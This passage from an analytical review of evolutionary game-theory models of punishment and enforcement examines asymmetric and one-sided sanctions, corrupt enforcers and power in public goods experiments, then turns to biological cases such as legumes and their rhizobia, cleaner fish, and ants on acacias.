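The other result is that social welfare was higher in the divided population at every ratio that Feng and colleagues examined. Their framework comes from *Cooperation versus social welfare*, a review by Han, Song and colleagues (2026) that defines welfare as the population's total payoff. Fines and punishment costs both reduce this total. Han and colleagues argue that welfare should be the main objective in designing incentives, since the cost of securing the last bit of cooperation can be more than it is worth. The total does not reflect who gains and who loses, so a fine on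 a free rider counts as much as an equal loss to a contributor.

In a well-mixed population with a fraction x of cooperators, the average payoff per player under uniform punishment is

(r − 1)x − (N−1)(γ+λ)x(1−x)

The first part is the gain from contributions, and the second is the loss from punishment. This loss is greatest when cooperators and defectors are equally common, and there is no loss when either is absent. When two equal groups cooperate equally, intergroup punishment halves the loss and doesn't change the gain from contributions.

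This can easily outweigh a difference in cooperation. In an example with five players, r = 2.5, a cost of 1 and a fine of 5, mutation keeps a few defectors in the population. If 90% cooperate under uniform punishment, contributions add 1.35 per player but punishment destroys 2.16, so the average player is 0.81 worse off than if nobody had contributed or punished. If only 88% cooperate under intergroup punishment, contributions add 1.32 and punishment destroys 1.27, so the average player is 0.05 better off.

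Larger fines can also move cooperation and welfare in opposite directions within a single population. Feng and colleagues call the two misaligned when a small increase in the ratio of fine to cost raises one and lowers the other. If uniform fines in the example rise from 1 to 2 and cooperation goes up from 90% to 91%, the extra contributions add 0.015 per player, but punishment destroys 0.98 instead of 0.72.

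Feng and colleagues recommend that managers of organisations with several groups coordinate punishment across them, arguing that this improves welfare more than uniform enforcement does. Their results support less punishment than the uniform rule prescribes. But a manager could get the same saving by halving all fines and their costs, or by having people punish every second offence, whoever committed it. Either would avoid the main weakness of the group rule, that a large group has little to fear from a small one.

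## Unequal and one-sided punishment

A small group can make up for its size by punishing harder. If only three in ten of the workers on the irrigation channel come from one village, they could still restrain the rest by imposing larger fines. Feng and colleagues allow for this by letting the two groups impose different fines and pay different amounts to punish. They conclude that symmetry stabilises cooperation and that asymmetry creates an "Achilles' heel" in enforcement. But their equations imply that each group must have enough to fear from the other, and that equal fines are the best way to achieve this only when the groups are the same size.

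### Expected fines

Let γ_A be the fine that a cooperator in A imposes on a defector in B, and γ_B the fine in the other direction. Punishing reduces the payoff of a member of A by λ_A and that of a member of B by λ_B. The rest of the model is unchanged.

As with equal fines, full cooperation is stable if a lone defector in either group would lose more in fines than the 1 − r/N it saves. For defectors in B and in A respectively, this requires

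(N−1)γ_A·α > 1 − r/N and (N−1)γ_B·(1−α) > 1 − r/N

The smaller of γ_A·α and γ_B·(1−α) therefore determines whether full cooperation is stable. Extra punishment of the group that already faces the greater threat does not make it more stable. The punishment costs do not appear in this condition because nobody needs punishing when everybody cooperates, but they do affect how many cooperators the population needs to reach full cooperation.

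With five players, the condition gives these thresholds:

| A's share | Fine by A | Fine by B | Expected fines on a defector in B | Expected fines on a defector in A | r must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 2.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 3.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 3.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 2.6 |

The average fine is 0.3 in every row. When A is the minority, letting it fine twice as heavily as B lowers the threshold from 3.2 to 2.6, so unequal fines can offset unequal group sizes. When A is the majority, the same inequality raises the threshold from 2.6 to 3.4.

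Feng and colleagues calculate that the hard-to-restrain group changes at α* = γ_B/(γ_A + γ_B), which is one third for fines of 0.4 and 0.2. The threshold is higher at α = 0.6 than at α = 0.3 because A's members have become the ones who are hard to restrain. Only B's members may punish them, and B is a minority with a small fine. Feng and colleagues instead attribute the low threshold to the dominance of A's cooperators and the higher one to the decline of that dominance, but A is twice as large at α = 0.6.

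For a fixed total of the two fines, the threshold is lowest when γ_A/γ_B = (1−α)/α, which makes the expected fines equal. A group with a tenth of the population would then fine nine times as heavily as the other. The benefit is still limited, because members of the two groups seldom meet. With fines of 0.54 and 0.06, r must exceed 3.9, compared with 4.4 when both fines are 0.3.

### The simulations of growing asymmetry

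The main evidence that asymmetric punishment harms cooperation comes from a set of runs in which Feng and colleagues gradually lower both γ_B, the fine on defectors in A, and λ_A, the payoff A gives up to punish. They keep N = 5, r = 3, α = 0.4, γ_A = 0.4 and λ_B = 0.2, and start each run at x_A = 0.3 and x_B = 0.4, as in their example with equal fines. As the asymmetry grows, cooperation eventually collapses in both groups, and they conclude that unfair punishment inevitably ends in universal defection.

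The starting point explains much of this. With unequal fines and costs, the saddle lies at

x_A* = [1 − r/N + λ_B(N−1)α] / [(N−1)(γ_A+λ_B)]

x_B* = [1 − r/N + λ_A(N−1)(1−α)] / [(N−1)(γ_B+λ_A)]

Only γ_B and λ_A vary between the runs, so x_A* stays at 0.30, which is where A starts. Cooperation therefore takes over if x_B* is below 0.40 and dies out if it is above. The last column of the table gives the outcome when both groups have the same fine and the same cost, each set to the average of the two groups' values in that run. These outcomes come from a new calculation.

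| γ_B | λ_A | x_B* | Outcome from the start at 0.3 and 0.4 | Outcome with equal fines and costs of the same average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.37 | cooperation | cooperation |
| 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.37 | cooperation | cooperation |
| 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.38 | cooperation | cooperation |
| 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.42 | defection | defection |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.52 | defection | defection |

The last two columns agree in every row. Lowering γ_B without raising γ_A reduces the total of the two fines from 0.8 to 0.6, and cooperation also collapses from the same start under symmetric punishment of that strength. In the last row, with two fines of 0.3 and two costs of 0.125, both groups would improve only if x_A were above 0.35 and x_B above 0.41, and neither starting value is that high. The runs show that weaker punishment can cause collapse when a population starts very close to the threshold, but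 they give no reason to attribute the collapse to the inequality.

When both costs are 0.2 and the fines add up to 0.8, the same start leads to full cooperation whether A fines 0.48 and B fines 0.32 or the other way round. A large enough imbalance destroys cooperation. If A fined 0.65 and B only 0.15, a defector in A would expect to lose 0.36 but would save 0.4.

The fully cooperative state does not disappear in the runs, as Feng and colleagues state. At γ_B = 0.2, a lone defector loses 0.48 in A and 0.64 in B, still more than the 0.4 it saves by defecting. Full cooperation stays stable until γ_B falls below one sixth, but its basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to it, shrinks. A population that began with x_A = 0.35 and x_B = 0.55 would reach full cooperation even in the most unequal run.

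Unequal severity has mixed effects in an undivided population too. *A double-edged sword* (2015) describes a spatial game among criminals, punishers and ordinary people, who commit no crimes but leave the punishing to others. A mix of punishers with three levels of severity was better than uniform punishers at displacing these second-order free riders, but it was generally no better at reducing crime and sometimes worse.

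### When only one group can punish

The case against asymmetry is much stronger when one group cannot punish at all. Set γ_B to zero, so that A can fine B's defectors but nobody can fine A's. The bracket that determines whether cooperation spreads in A becomes

r/N − 1 − λ_A(N−1)(1−α−x_B)

This expression is negative whenever r is below N. Contributors in A then earn less than free riders there, however many people in B cooperate, so cooperation in A declines from any starting point that includes a defector. Making punishment free for A would not help, because r/N − 1 would remain. A heavier fine would not help either, because γ_A does not appear in the expression.

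Cooperation can rise in B for a while. If B's members never punish, their bracket is r/N − 1 + γ_A(N−1)x_A. With the numbers from the simulations, this is positive as long as x_A is above 0.25, which means that more than 62.5% of A still contribute and punish. An observer during this period might credit A's punishers for the rise in B, although contributions in A are already falling. Once too few punishers remain, B's members also do better by defecting, and cooperation falls in B too. Doubling the fine that A imposes lowers the threshold to about 31% of A, which delays the collapse but does not prevent it.

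This result depends on three assumptions about the enforcers: they gain as much from free riding as anyone else, they punish only if they contribute, and they get no private gain from punishing. Small changes to the example show how much each assumption matters.

Suppose first that a contribution returned 1.2 to a member of A instead of 0.6. Members of A would then have a reason to contribute even without the threat of punishment. With a punishment cost of 0.1, cooperation would grow in A once more than one sixth of B cooperated, and full cooperation would be stable even though B could not punish anyone.

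If A's members kept punishing without contributing, a defector in B would still expect fines of 0.64, so everybody in B could go on contributing. B alone would then sustain the public good. Each contributor in B would earn 1.04 and each free-riding enforcer in A 1.44, compared with 2 for everyone if all contributed. A's members would also need a reason to stay ready to punish, since an enforcer who stopped would save the cost of punishing whenever somebody in B defected.

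A private gain could give enforcers such a reason. It could also keep them contributing, if it went only to enforcers who contributed and covered both the 0.4 they lost on each contribution and the cost of punishing.

### Unequal power in experiments

Feng and colleagues write that experiments support their view of symmetry, citing Fehr and Gächter among others. But Fehr and Gächter compared groups with and without punishment, and every punisher had the same power. *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace, 2010) tests the view more directly. Players in groups of four contributed to a public good and then paid one unit for each punishment point they assigned. In the unequal groups, each point from the one strong player took more from its target than a point from any of the three weak players. The experiment compared two equal arrangements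 with four unequal ones and, unlike the simulations above, controlled for average punishing power.

Nikiforakis and colleagues explain that there was no obvious prediction. A strong player might enforce cooperation alone, which would solve the problem of everyone waiting for somebody else to punish. But the strong player also had less to fear from the weak ones, so might free ride, and others might follow. The group also depended more on one person's willingness to punish.

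On average, the unequal groups cooperated as much as the equal ones and were just as efficient. Strong players contributed about as much as weak ones, punished more and earned more. They had the same monetary incentive to free ride as everyone else and less punishment to fear, so their contributions go against the prediction that cooperation decays first among those who are hardest to punish. The experiment did not test one-sided enforcement, though, because the three weak players could still punish the strong one.

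Those players did not learn who had punished them, so they could not retaliate. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) let players retaliate in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*. They had 120 people play in pairs, in games of 50 rounds. In each round, both partners earned one unit if they cooperated and nothing if they defected, while a lone defector earned three and the partner lost two. Each player could then spend one unit to punish, which took one unit from the partner if the punisher was weak and four if the punisher was strong. Everybody played one game with an equally strong partner and one with a stronger or weaker partner, and could sit out any round.

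Defecting always gained a player 2 in the current round, so a fine of 4 would outweigh it and a fine of 1 would not. People did cooperate more with partners who could fine them heavily:

| | With a weak partner | With a strong partner |
|---|---|---|
| Weak players cooperated in | 70% of rounds | 77% of rounds |
| Strong players cooperated in | 78% of rounds | 84% of rounds |

When a strong player met a weak one, the two cooperated almost equally often, at 78% and 77%. Only the weak player faced a fine large enough to matter, so something other than fines must have restrained the strong players.

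Partners' own choices probably influenced whether players cooperated. After defecting, players switched to cooperation 48% of the time if the partner had just cooperated, and 10% of the time if the partner had also defected. Being punished as well did not make them more likely to switch. Among strong players who had defected on a cooperating strong partner, 71% cooperated in the next round if the partner did not punish them, and 22% if the partner did. (Players chose whom to punish, so they may have punished partners who were unlikely to change anyway.) These results do not carry over easily to the two-group model, because a player in a pair can respond to a defector by defecting without hurting anyone else, while withholding a contribution in a working group of five also hurts the cooperators.

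Strength did not protect punishers from revenge either. Nobody retaliated against a weak punisher, but after a strong partner punished them, players punished back in more than a fifth of the rounds in which that partner cooperated. The whole experiment had only 107 opportunities to retaliate, so the exact rates are uncertain. Bone and colleagues suggest that a fine of 4 for a price of 1 may look like an attempt to get ahead rather than to uphold a rule, and so seem illegitimate. Weak players with strong partners also sat out 19% of rounds, which is a way to avoid punishment, but the two-group model has no option to sit out.

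Punishment may have worked poorly because players could only cooperate fully or not at all, so someone already cooperating in response to a partner's cooperation could not cooperate more when fined. *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2016) tested this with another 120 players, who chose how long to cooperate, from zero to five seconds. Both partners earned one unit for each second they cooperated together, and whoever stopped first received a bonus of six. A strong player's punishment now took six units, which cancelled the bonus. As before, people cooperated more with strong partners, and punishment by strong players did not increase cooperation in any condition. The threat of punishment by a strong player may matter more than its use. This is also true in the model near full cooperation, where nobody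 defects and nobody pays to punish.

These experiments gave strong and weak players the same incentive to free ride. Economists call a group *privileged* if some of its members gain from contributing whatever others do, like the members of A with a return of 1.2. In the calculation above, this change made one-sided enforcement work. *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups* finds that privileged groups were less effective than ordinary ones at using costly sanctions to raise everyone's contributions. Their members also aimed punishment less at the worst free riders. Reliable contributors therefore do not necessarily punish well, although the model assumes they do by making every cooperator punish.

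### Punishers who defect

In the 2015 experiment by Bone and colleagues, contributors punished defection more often than defectors did, but defectors also punished, contrary to the premise that only contributors do. Strong players who had cooperated punished 59% of their weak partners' defections, while those who had defected punished 27%. Among weak players facing strong partners, the figures were 31% and 11%. Punishment by a player who had also defected had no noticeable effect on the target's next move, so it did little to sustain cooperation, at least in pairs.

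*Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* (Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin, 2012) builds on an earlier model by Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán in which punishers may defect and are punished less severely than others when they do. In the model, defecting punishers benefit from punishing others because it leaves them more cooperators to exploit. They can keep non-punishers cooperating as long as the inequality of power is small. In the wasp *Dolichovespula sylvestris*, for example, defectors and queens seem to do most of the punishing.

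Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin then add a tiny benefit that cooperators give to punishers, such as a slight rise in social status. Individuals meet in pairs, and each may cooperate or defect and may punish or not, which gives four strategies. Universal defection is always stable. A corrupt society, in which defecting punishers make up the whole population or live alongside cooperators who do not punish, can also be stable. What they call a righteous society, made up wholly or mostly of punishers who cooperate, can be stable too. Apart from a narrow range of borderline cases, a righteous society is stable if the penalties on ordinary defectors and on defecting punishers both exceed the temptation to defect.

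This closely resembles the expected-fine condition. The penalties can be unequal, and the punishers can be the privileged ones who face the smaller penalty, provided it is still large enough. But these punishers also punish one another, whereas in the two-group model only B punishes A's defectors, so the penalty on A is zero if B is powerless.

The outcome also depends on the starting point. In the simulations, populations that began with nearly everyone cooperating and no punishment ended in defection or corruption, never in righteousness. Corrupt populations could become righteous if penalties became both harsher and more equal. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin find that righteous societies have higher total payoffs than corrupt ones, so corruption's ability to sustain some cooperation is a poor reason to tolerate it.

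*Hypocrisy and Corruption* describes a model in which some individuals have more power than others, and the powerful punish more easily and escape punishment more often. Punishment again evolves and supports high levels of altruism, though some of the punishing strategies that support it are less virtuous than others. In both models, cooperation can survive enforcers who break the rules themselves, but those enforcers benefit from making others obey them, unlike the enforcers in the one-sided case above.

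### Enforcers who take bribes

Bribes can provide a motive of this kind. *Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in a population with probabilistic corrupt enforcers* (Liu, Chen and Szolnoki, 2019) models a population of cooperators, defectors and punishers. Punishers contribute to the public good and pay an extra G into a fund for punishment. When a punisher meets a defector, there is a probability s of a bribe, in which the defector pays h and the punisher receives b. Otherwise, the defector pays a fine B. The model keeps the premises that enforcers face the same dilemma and contribute, but lets them profit from their position. The population is undivided, so any player can become an enforcer by imitation.

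Without bribes, punishers always earn G less than cooperators, who enjoy the same public good, and second-order free riding eliminates them. With bribes, punishers earn more than cooperators if the share of defectors is above G/[s(N−1)b]. Liu and colleagues give examples with N = 5, r = 3, and G and B both equal to 0.5:

| Defector pays h | Punisher receives b | Chance of a bribe s | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
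| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | stable mixture of 24.9% cooperators, 19.5% defectors and 55.6% punishers |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | stable mixture of 82% punishers and 18% defectors |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | endless cycles around a fixed mixture |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | growing cycles, in which each type dominates in turn |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | everybody defects |

Pure cooperators disappear in the second row, but punishers still contribute to the public good. About four fifths of the population contribute in both stable mixtures.

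However, the stable mixtures of cooperators, defectors and punishers depend on the odd assumption that a punisher's expected income from a defector, sb, exceeds the defector's expected loss, (1−s)B + sh. If punishers receive exactly what defectors pay, b equals h and the condition becomes 0 > (1−s)B, which can never hold. In the stable examples, the punisher receives eight times what the defector hands over. A bribe might be worth more to the official than what the briber gives up if it is a favour, but not if it is money. When b and h are equal, as in the third and fourth rows, cooperation at best rises and falls in cycles.

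In these cycles, defecting is profitable when most people cooperate. As defectors become common, enforcers collect many bribes and multiply. Once enforcers are common, few defectors remain to bribe them, and players who don't pay into the punishment fund do better. Liu and colleagues regard this as a way for cooperation to survive, even if every enforcer is corrupt. But in growing cycles, each type's low points get lower, and in a finite population the punishers could easily die out by chance during one of theirs, after which defectors would take over.

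Even in the best case, bribes cannot sustain full cooperation, because punishers lose that income as defectors disappear. In the first example, punishers do better than cooperators only while at least 19.5% of the population defects. Appointed enforcers with a salary do not depend on offenders for their income.

An experiment by Muthukrishna and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues, gives further reason for caution. The possibility of bribery substantially reduced contributions to a public good. Anti-corruption measures helped under some conditions, but they could reduce contributions further where leaders were weak and economic potential was poor.

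*Corruption drives the emergence of civil society* models a population in which both a central authority and ordinary people can punish. Punishment by the authority stops sustaining cooperation once some players can bribe the authority. A weaker authority then does better than a strong one, because it leaves room for peers to punish, which restores cooperation.

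## One-sided sanctions that benefit the enforcer

One-sided enforcement collapsed in the two-group model because enforcers gained nothing by punishing. Outside the model, punishers often do gain. The biologists Clutton-Brock and Parker included this gain in their definition of punishment, which Raihani and Bshary set out in three steps. One individual cheats and lowers a partner's payoff, the partner accepts a temporary loss to harm the cheat, and the cheat then cooperates more, which raises the partner's payoff. If cheats reliably respond this way, enforcers have a selfish reason to keep punishing, even if nobody can punish them.

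### When a sanction pays for itself

Suppose that a sanction costs the punisher λ now and has a probability p of making the partner cooperate from then on. The partner's cooperation is worth g per round to the punisher, and after each round there is a probability w that the two will meet again. They can expect w/(1−w) further rounds, so punishing pays if

p·g·w/(1−w) > λ

In a working group of five with r = 3, a reformed free rider adds 0.6 per round to the punisher's payoff. If punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff by 0.2 and half the targets reform, the punisher gains overall when w is above 0.4. In the two-group model, each working group is drawn anew from a huge population, so w is practically zero and punishers do not recover what they lose by punishing.

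The other members of the group also gain 0.6 from the reformed free rider, without punishing anyone. Raihani and Bshary suggest that punishment is often a volunteer's dilemma, in which one punisher is enough and everyone would prefer that someone else do it. This problem disappears if only one individual can punish, which is one advantage of one-sided enforcement.

An enforcer can also replace a bad partner instead of reforming it. If the current partner provides u per round, a newcomer provides m on average, and finding one lowers the enforcer's payoff by s, then replacement benefits the enforcer if (m − u)·w/(1−w) > s. This strategy, called partner choice, works only if the available candidates are better on average than the current partner.

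A host that stops feeding a useless partner saves the food, so λ is negative and the first inequality holds even if the partner never improves. Raihani and Bshary would not call this sanction punishment, but it can deter cheating just as well if the partner loses enough.

In Liu and Guo's *Advantageous punishers in nature* (2010), enforcers gain immediately. Each contributor bears a cost c to produce a benefit b. Everyone shares a fraction q of the benefit, but contributors can secure the remaining (1−q)b for themselves at a second cost, equal to k times the share of defectors in the population. Doing this is better than just contributing if k is below (1−q)b. If (1−q)b exceeds c + k, they also do better than defectors, even when nearly everybody defects. A private gain of this kind could have saved the one-sided enforcers.

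Liu and Guo give the example of lions that keep hyenas off a carcass. The lions profit whether or not the hyenas learn anything, so this is closer to guarding property than to punishment. Second-order free riders can still spread by drift once the defectors are gone, but a population of 100 with rare mutations would consist entirely of guards about 98% of the time.

### The least an enforcer must give

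Paying a partner for good behaviour also uses up resources. Frean and Abraham (2003), in *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations*, calculate how little a host can get away with giving the microbes that live inside it. A microbe cooperates to a degree s, between 0 and 1, at a cost of c per unit. The host gives back H₀ if the microbe does nothing and H₁ if it cooperates fully, with proportional amounts in between. Each unit the host gives is worth b to the microbe, whose payoff is therefore

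b[H₀ + (H₁ − H₀)s] − cs

This rises with s only if H₁ − H₀ > c/b. What matters is the difference between the two responses, so a host that is equally generous to all its microbes gives them no reason to cooperate. With b = 4 and c = 1 on both sides, the outcomes are as follows, assuming that the microbes adapt to whatever terms the host sets:

| Host gives an idle microbe | Host gives a fully cooperative one | Microbe's best response | Host's payoff | Microbe's payoff |
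|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no cooperation | −1 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | full cooperation | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.5 | full cooperation | 3.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.26 | full cooperation | 3.74 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.2 | no cooperation | 0 | 0 |

The host does best by giving barely more than a quarter. Hosts evolved towards this minimum in simulations with 100 hosts, each containing 25 microbes, where the microbe population turned over 25 times for each turnover of the host population. The microbes' average payoff fell below a tenth of the hosts'. So one-sided enforcement can be stable and still leave the weaker side with very little. In the model, the only check on the host is that the microbes stop cooperating if it gives too little. The microbes can't leave, as a real host's partners might. Cooperation collapsed on both sides when hosts responded to their microbes' average behaviour instead of to each microbe.

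Frean and Abraham think this explains why microbes seem to gain so little from their hosts, and say that most of the bacteria in legume roots hardly reproduce there. That claim is hard to reconcile with later descriptions. According to *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* (2025), a single bacterium that infects a root can have many millions of descendants within a few weeks.

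### Legumes and their bacteria

These bacteria, called rhizobia, live in nodules, which are small swellings on the roots of peas, beans and other legumes. They convert nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, a process called nitrogen fixation, and the plant supplies them with carbon. Fixation takes energy that the bacteria could use to grow. A plant usually houses several strains, so a strain that fixes little can live off a plant that the others keep healthy. This is the free-rider problem of the public goods game, except that the plant controls what each nodule receives.

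West, Kiers and colleagues, in *Sanctions and mutualism stability*, use a model to show that natural selection can favour plants that send more resources to the nodules that fix more nitrogen. They had already argued that rhizobia would fix appreciable amounts of nitrogen only if plants did this. Together, the two arguments explain both sides of the exchange, because a plant can benefit from favouring the better nodules even if other plants do not.

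Kiers and colleagues tested the idea on soybeans in 2003. They replaced the nitrogen in the air around the roots with argon, which cut fixation to about 1% of normal without changing the bacterial strain. They did this with whole plants (11 pairs), with one half of a divided root system (12 plants) and with single nodules (six repeats). The bacteria deprived of nitrogen had about half the reproductive success of those that could fix it normally. In the last two tests, one plant carried both kinds of nodule and the nitrogen-fixing nodules grew heavier, so the difference cannot be due to a generally unhealthy plant. Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues call the experiment elegant in *Reply to Kiers et al* (2011), but they interpret such results differently.

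Kiers and colleagues calculated that even 1% of normal fixation would have let the idle bacteria quadruple during the ten days of the single-nodule test, so a shortage of nitrogen probably doesn't explain why they reproduced less. Within 48 hours, the oxygen level inside idle nodules had fallen and their walls had become less permeable to oxygen, which suggests that the plant was restricting the supply. A natural cheat might lose less than half its offspring, because it would probably save more energy than these bacteria did. In argon, the enzyme that fixes nitrogen keeps running and makes hydrogen instead.

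The plant's response also varies with how much nitrogen the bacteria fix. Kiers (2006) set nitrogen fixation at about 1, 17, 33, 50 and 100% of its potential and found that the bacteria's reproductive success rose as fixation increased.

*Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* (2017) found that peas did not favour good strains of bacteria before nodules formed, so they seem to rely on sanctions afterwards. In *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, Underwood and Poole (2026) infected peas with a normal strain and an impaired one in ratios from 1:9 to 9:1. Nodules with the impaired strain were small when they were rare and approached normal size when they were in the majority. On divided roots, the difference between strains was the same whether they shared both halves or had one each, so the plant must compare nodules across its whole root system.

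A plant benefits from cutting off a mediocre nodule if a better one can use the carbon, but a plant with only mediocre nodules would lose most of its nitrogen by doing so. Cheating bacteria are therefore safer when they are common, as defectors are in the models of the earlier sections.

The plant also cannot single out a cheat that shares a nodule with a better strain. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, found that peas cut supplies to these mixed nodules, harming both strains equally. A poor strain therefore gains little by sharing a nodule with a good one, but the good strain loses supplies because of its neighbour.

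Underwood and colleagues also measured how sanctions affect the bacteria. After 28 days, sanctioned nodules contained fewer of the swollen cells that fix nitrogen, but in peas those cells never reproduce. The bacteria that can reproduce were smaller but no fewer. In an earlier experiment, their numbers had dropped sharply by day 56, so the main penalty may come late. Nodule size at 28 days, which Underwood and Poole measured, is therefore a better guide to what the plant supplies than to how many descendants a cheat loses.

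Even an effective sanction may not be enough to preserve cooperative bacteria. In a model by Akçay and Simms (2011), less cooperative strains always have an advantage across the population, whatever happens on a single plant. Cooperative strains survive in the model only because they benefit from a healthier host and because a strain's cooperativeness is genetically linked to what else it has to offer.

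### Punishment, choice or good housekeeping

The argument over legumes is partly about whether the plants punish at all. In *Economic contract theory tests models of mutualism*, Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues (2010) separate two explanations. Under what they call *host sanctions*, hosts have evolved to punish cheats at some loss to themselves. Under *partner fidelity feedback*, a partner that harms its host suffers automatically because the host has less to give back. Plants routinely withdraw resources from damaged or unproductive shoots, flowers and roots, and may treat an idle nodule the same way. In their model, such punishment by hosts is unlikely to evolve from scratch, and they conclude that the published data on legumes fit feedback better.

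Both explanations predict that cheats will suffer, so a more useful test is what happens to cooperative bacteria when the plant no longer needs them. Weyl and colleagues point out that feedback predicts nodules will also shut down when the soil provides enough nitrogen, even if their bacteria are still fixing nitrogen. Kiers's finding that added nitrate made sanctions harsher fits this prediction. In the 2003 experiment, however, idle nodules became less permeable to oxygen, whereas a shortage of nitrogen in the soil normally makes nodules more permeable. The plant's response was therefore specific to the nodule that had stopped working. But a response can be specific without harming the plant, and both sides accept that the plant benefits directly from withdrawing resources from a poor nodule.

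If the response saves the plant resources, there is no second-order free riding to explain, because a plant that stopped sanctioning would immediately be worse off. However, the sanction then depends on the plant's needs rather than on how the bacteria behave, so even cooperative bacteria can lose their supplies when the plant can get nitrogen from fertiliser using fewer resources.

Some of the plant's responses do seem to use a lot of its resources. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* reports that the plant stops the exchange with cheats and also activates its defences against them. *Managing Friends and Foes* (2024) reports a trade-off between sanctioning bacteria in mixed nodules and defending the plant against its enemies. Either effect could make λ positive, although a plant may use the same defences against any microbe that doesn't benefit it.

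Similar questions arise for fig trees, which can reduce the number of offspring left by wasps that fail to pollinate them. Jandér, Herre and Simms (2012) describe the lower success of uncooperative partners as a by-product of the host sending resources where they benefit it most. The title of a later paper by Jandér and Herre (2016), *Host sanctions in Panamanian Ficus are likely based on selective resource allocation*, suggests the same explanation.

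### Plants and fungi that can both withhold

Rhizobia in a nodule can trade with only one plant. Mycorrhizal fungi, which live in and around roots and trade phosphorus and other nutrients for carbon, often connect to several plants at once, and each plant may host several fungi. Either side can therefore shift its trade to another partner.

Kiers, Duhamel and colleagues (2011), in *Reciprocal rewards stabilize cooperation in the mycorrhizal symbiosis*, reported that plants and fungi each reward better partners. When several fungal species shared the roots of one plant, more of the plant's carbon went to the species that supplied more phosphorus. In cultures where one fungus had access to roots with different amounts of sugar, it passed more phosphorus to the roots that provided more carbon. Because enforcement is reciprocal, the fungi should get better terms than the trapped microbes in Frean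 and Abraham's calculation. But neither side appears to lose anything by rewarding good partners, so the experiments show partner choice, or a preference in trading, more clearly than punishment.

The exchange might remain stable even without selective rewards. In *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co-evolution model explains mutualism stability* (2025), plant and fungus stay cooperative because each grows larger when the other does and so has more to trade. However, the model includes only one plant and one fungus. When several fungi share a plant, a cheat can benefit from growth that the other fungi supported, so selective rewards matter.

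### Cleaner fish

Male cleaner fish provide a better example of punishment in the strict sense. Cleaners eat parasites off larger fish, known as clients, but prefer to eat the clients' protective mucus. A client that loses mucus may chase the cleaner or swim away. When a male and a female clean the same client and the female takes mucus, the male also loses a meal. Raihani and Bshary describe males punishing their partners for taking mucus.

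In the experiments behind this claim, Raihani and other biologists used a plate of food in place of a client fish. The plate held fish flakes and the prawn that cleaners prefer, and the experimenters removed it as soon as a fish ate prawn. Males chased females that had ended the meal this way, and the females were then less likely to eat prawn. All three steps of Clutton-Brock and Parker's definition are present. The male uses energy in the chase and recovers it through longer meals, so w is high and nobody else can punish the female for him.

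In a later experiment, males punished more severely when the plate was more valuable, as the inequality predicts, but also when the female was close to them in size. Female cleaners can turn into males if they grow large enough, so a well-fed female may become a rival. Males might therefore punish to limit a female's growth as well as to improve her behaviour.

The fish have different roles within one species, and larger fish have more power. A female has no comparable way to punish a male who eats mucus, but the client can punish him by leaving. The threat of losing clients can induce cleaners to eat food they like less. The male's restraint therefore depends on the client, which he cannot coerce, and it should weaken where clients have no other cleaners to visit.

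### Do ants and acacias punish each other?

There is little evidence that acacias and the ants that live on them punish each other, though they seem to be another case of enforcement in both directions. The tree provides hollow thorns and nectar, the ants attack animals that eat its leaves, and either could in principle withhold its part.

The best evidence on the plant's side comes from a different species, the Amazonian shrub *Cordia nodosa*, where ants live in chambers on the shoots whose leaves they protect. Edwards, Hassall and colleagues (2006), whom Weyl and colleagues cite, found that the chambers fared worse on shoots that had lost their leaves. Ants that let insects eat the leaves would therefore lose housing. But a plant would benefit from withdrawing resources from a leafless shoot even if no ants lived there, so this could be the same automatic withdrawal as in legumes.

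Palmer, Stanton and colleagues (2008) examined African acacias that fences had protected from large herbivores for ten years. The trees produced less nectar and housing for their ants, although the ants had not shirked and merely had less to guard against. How much a tree provided depended on its need for protection, much as how much a legume provides to its bacteria depends on its need for nitrogen.

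In the other direction, the ant species that relied on nectar became more harmful to the trees as the rewards declined. It also lost ground to a species that does not need the rewards, and trees occupied by that species suffered more beetle attacks and died twice as often. A tree that cuts its rewards can therefore suffer serious harm. But the harm is punishment only if it brings the nectar back, or at least evolved because it does, and the experiment provides no evidence of either. Hungry ants looking for food elsewhere would behave in much the same way.

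### Appointed and elected punishers

People can deliberately create one-sided enforcement by giving one person the power to punish. *Constraining free riding in public goods games* (O'Gorman, Henrich and van Vugt, 2009) compared groups in which everybody could punish with groups in which only one member could. Cooperation rose to the same level in both, but the groups with a single punisher earned more. When only one person can punish, several people can't each pay to fine the same offender.

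The three researchers think altruism made the punishers willing to pay. If they are right, the arrangement worked without meeting the condition for self-interested punishment, but its success depends on who receives the power to punish. A selfish appointee could leave that power unused or use it to gain an advantage over others. Raihani and Bshary cite a one-shot public goods game in which free riders punished as much as cooperators did, so someone's readiness to punish is not good evidence that they would be a good enforcer.

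An election may help a group choose its enforcer. Baldassarri and Grossman (2011), in *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, ran a public goods game with 1,543 Ugandan farmers in which a single monitor could punish. Some groups elected the monitor and others got one at random. Having a monitor raised contributions, and people responded more strongly to an elected one, perhaps because they accept a penalty more readily from someone they chose. The experiment is weaker evidence that elected monitors use their power better.

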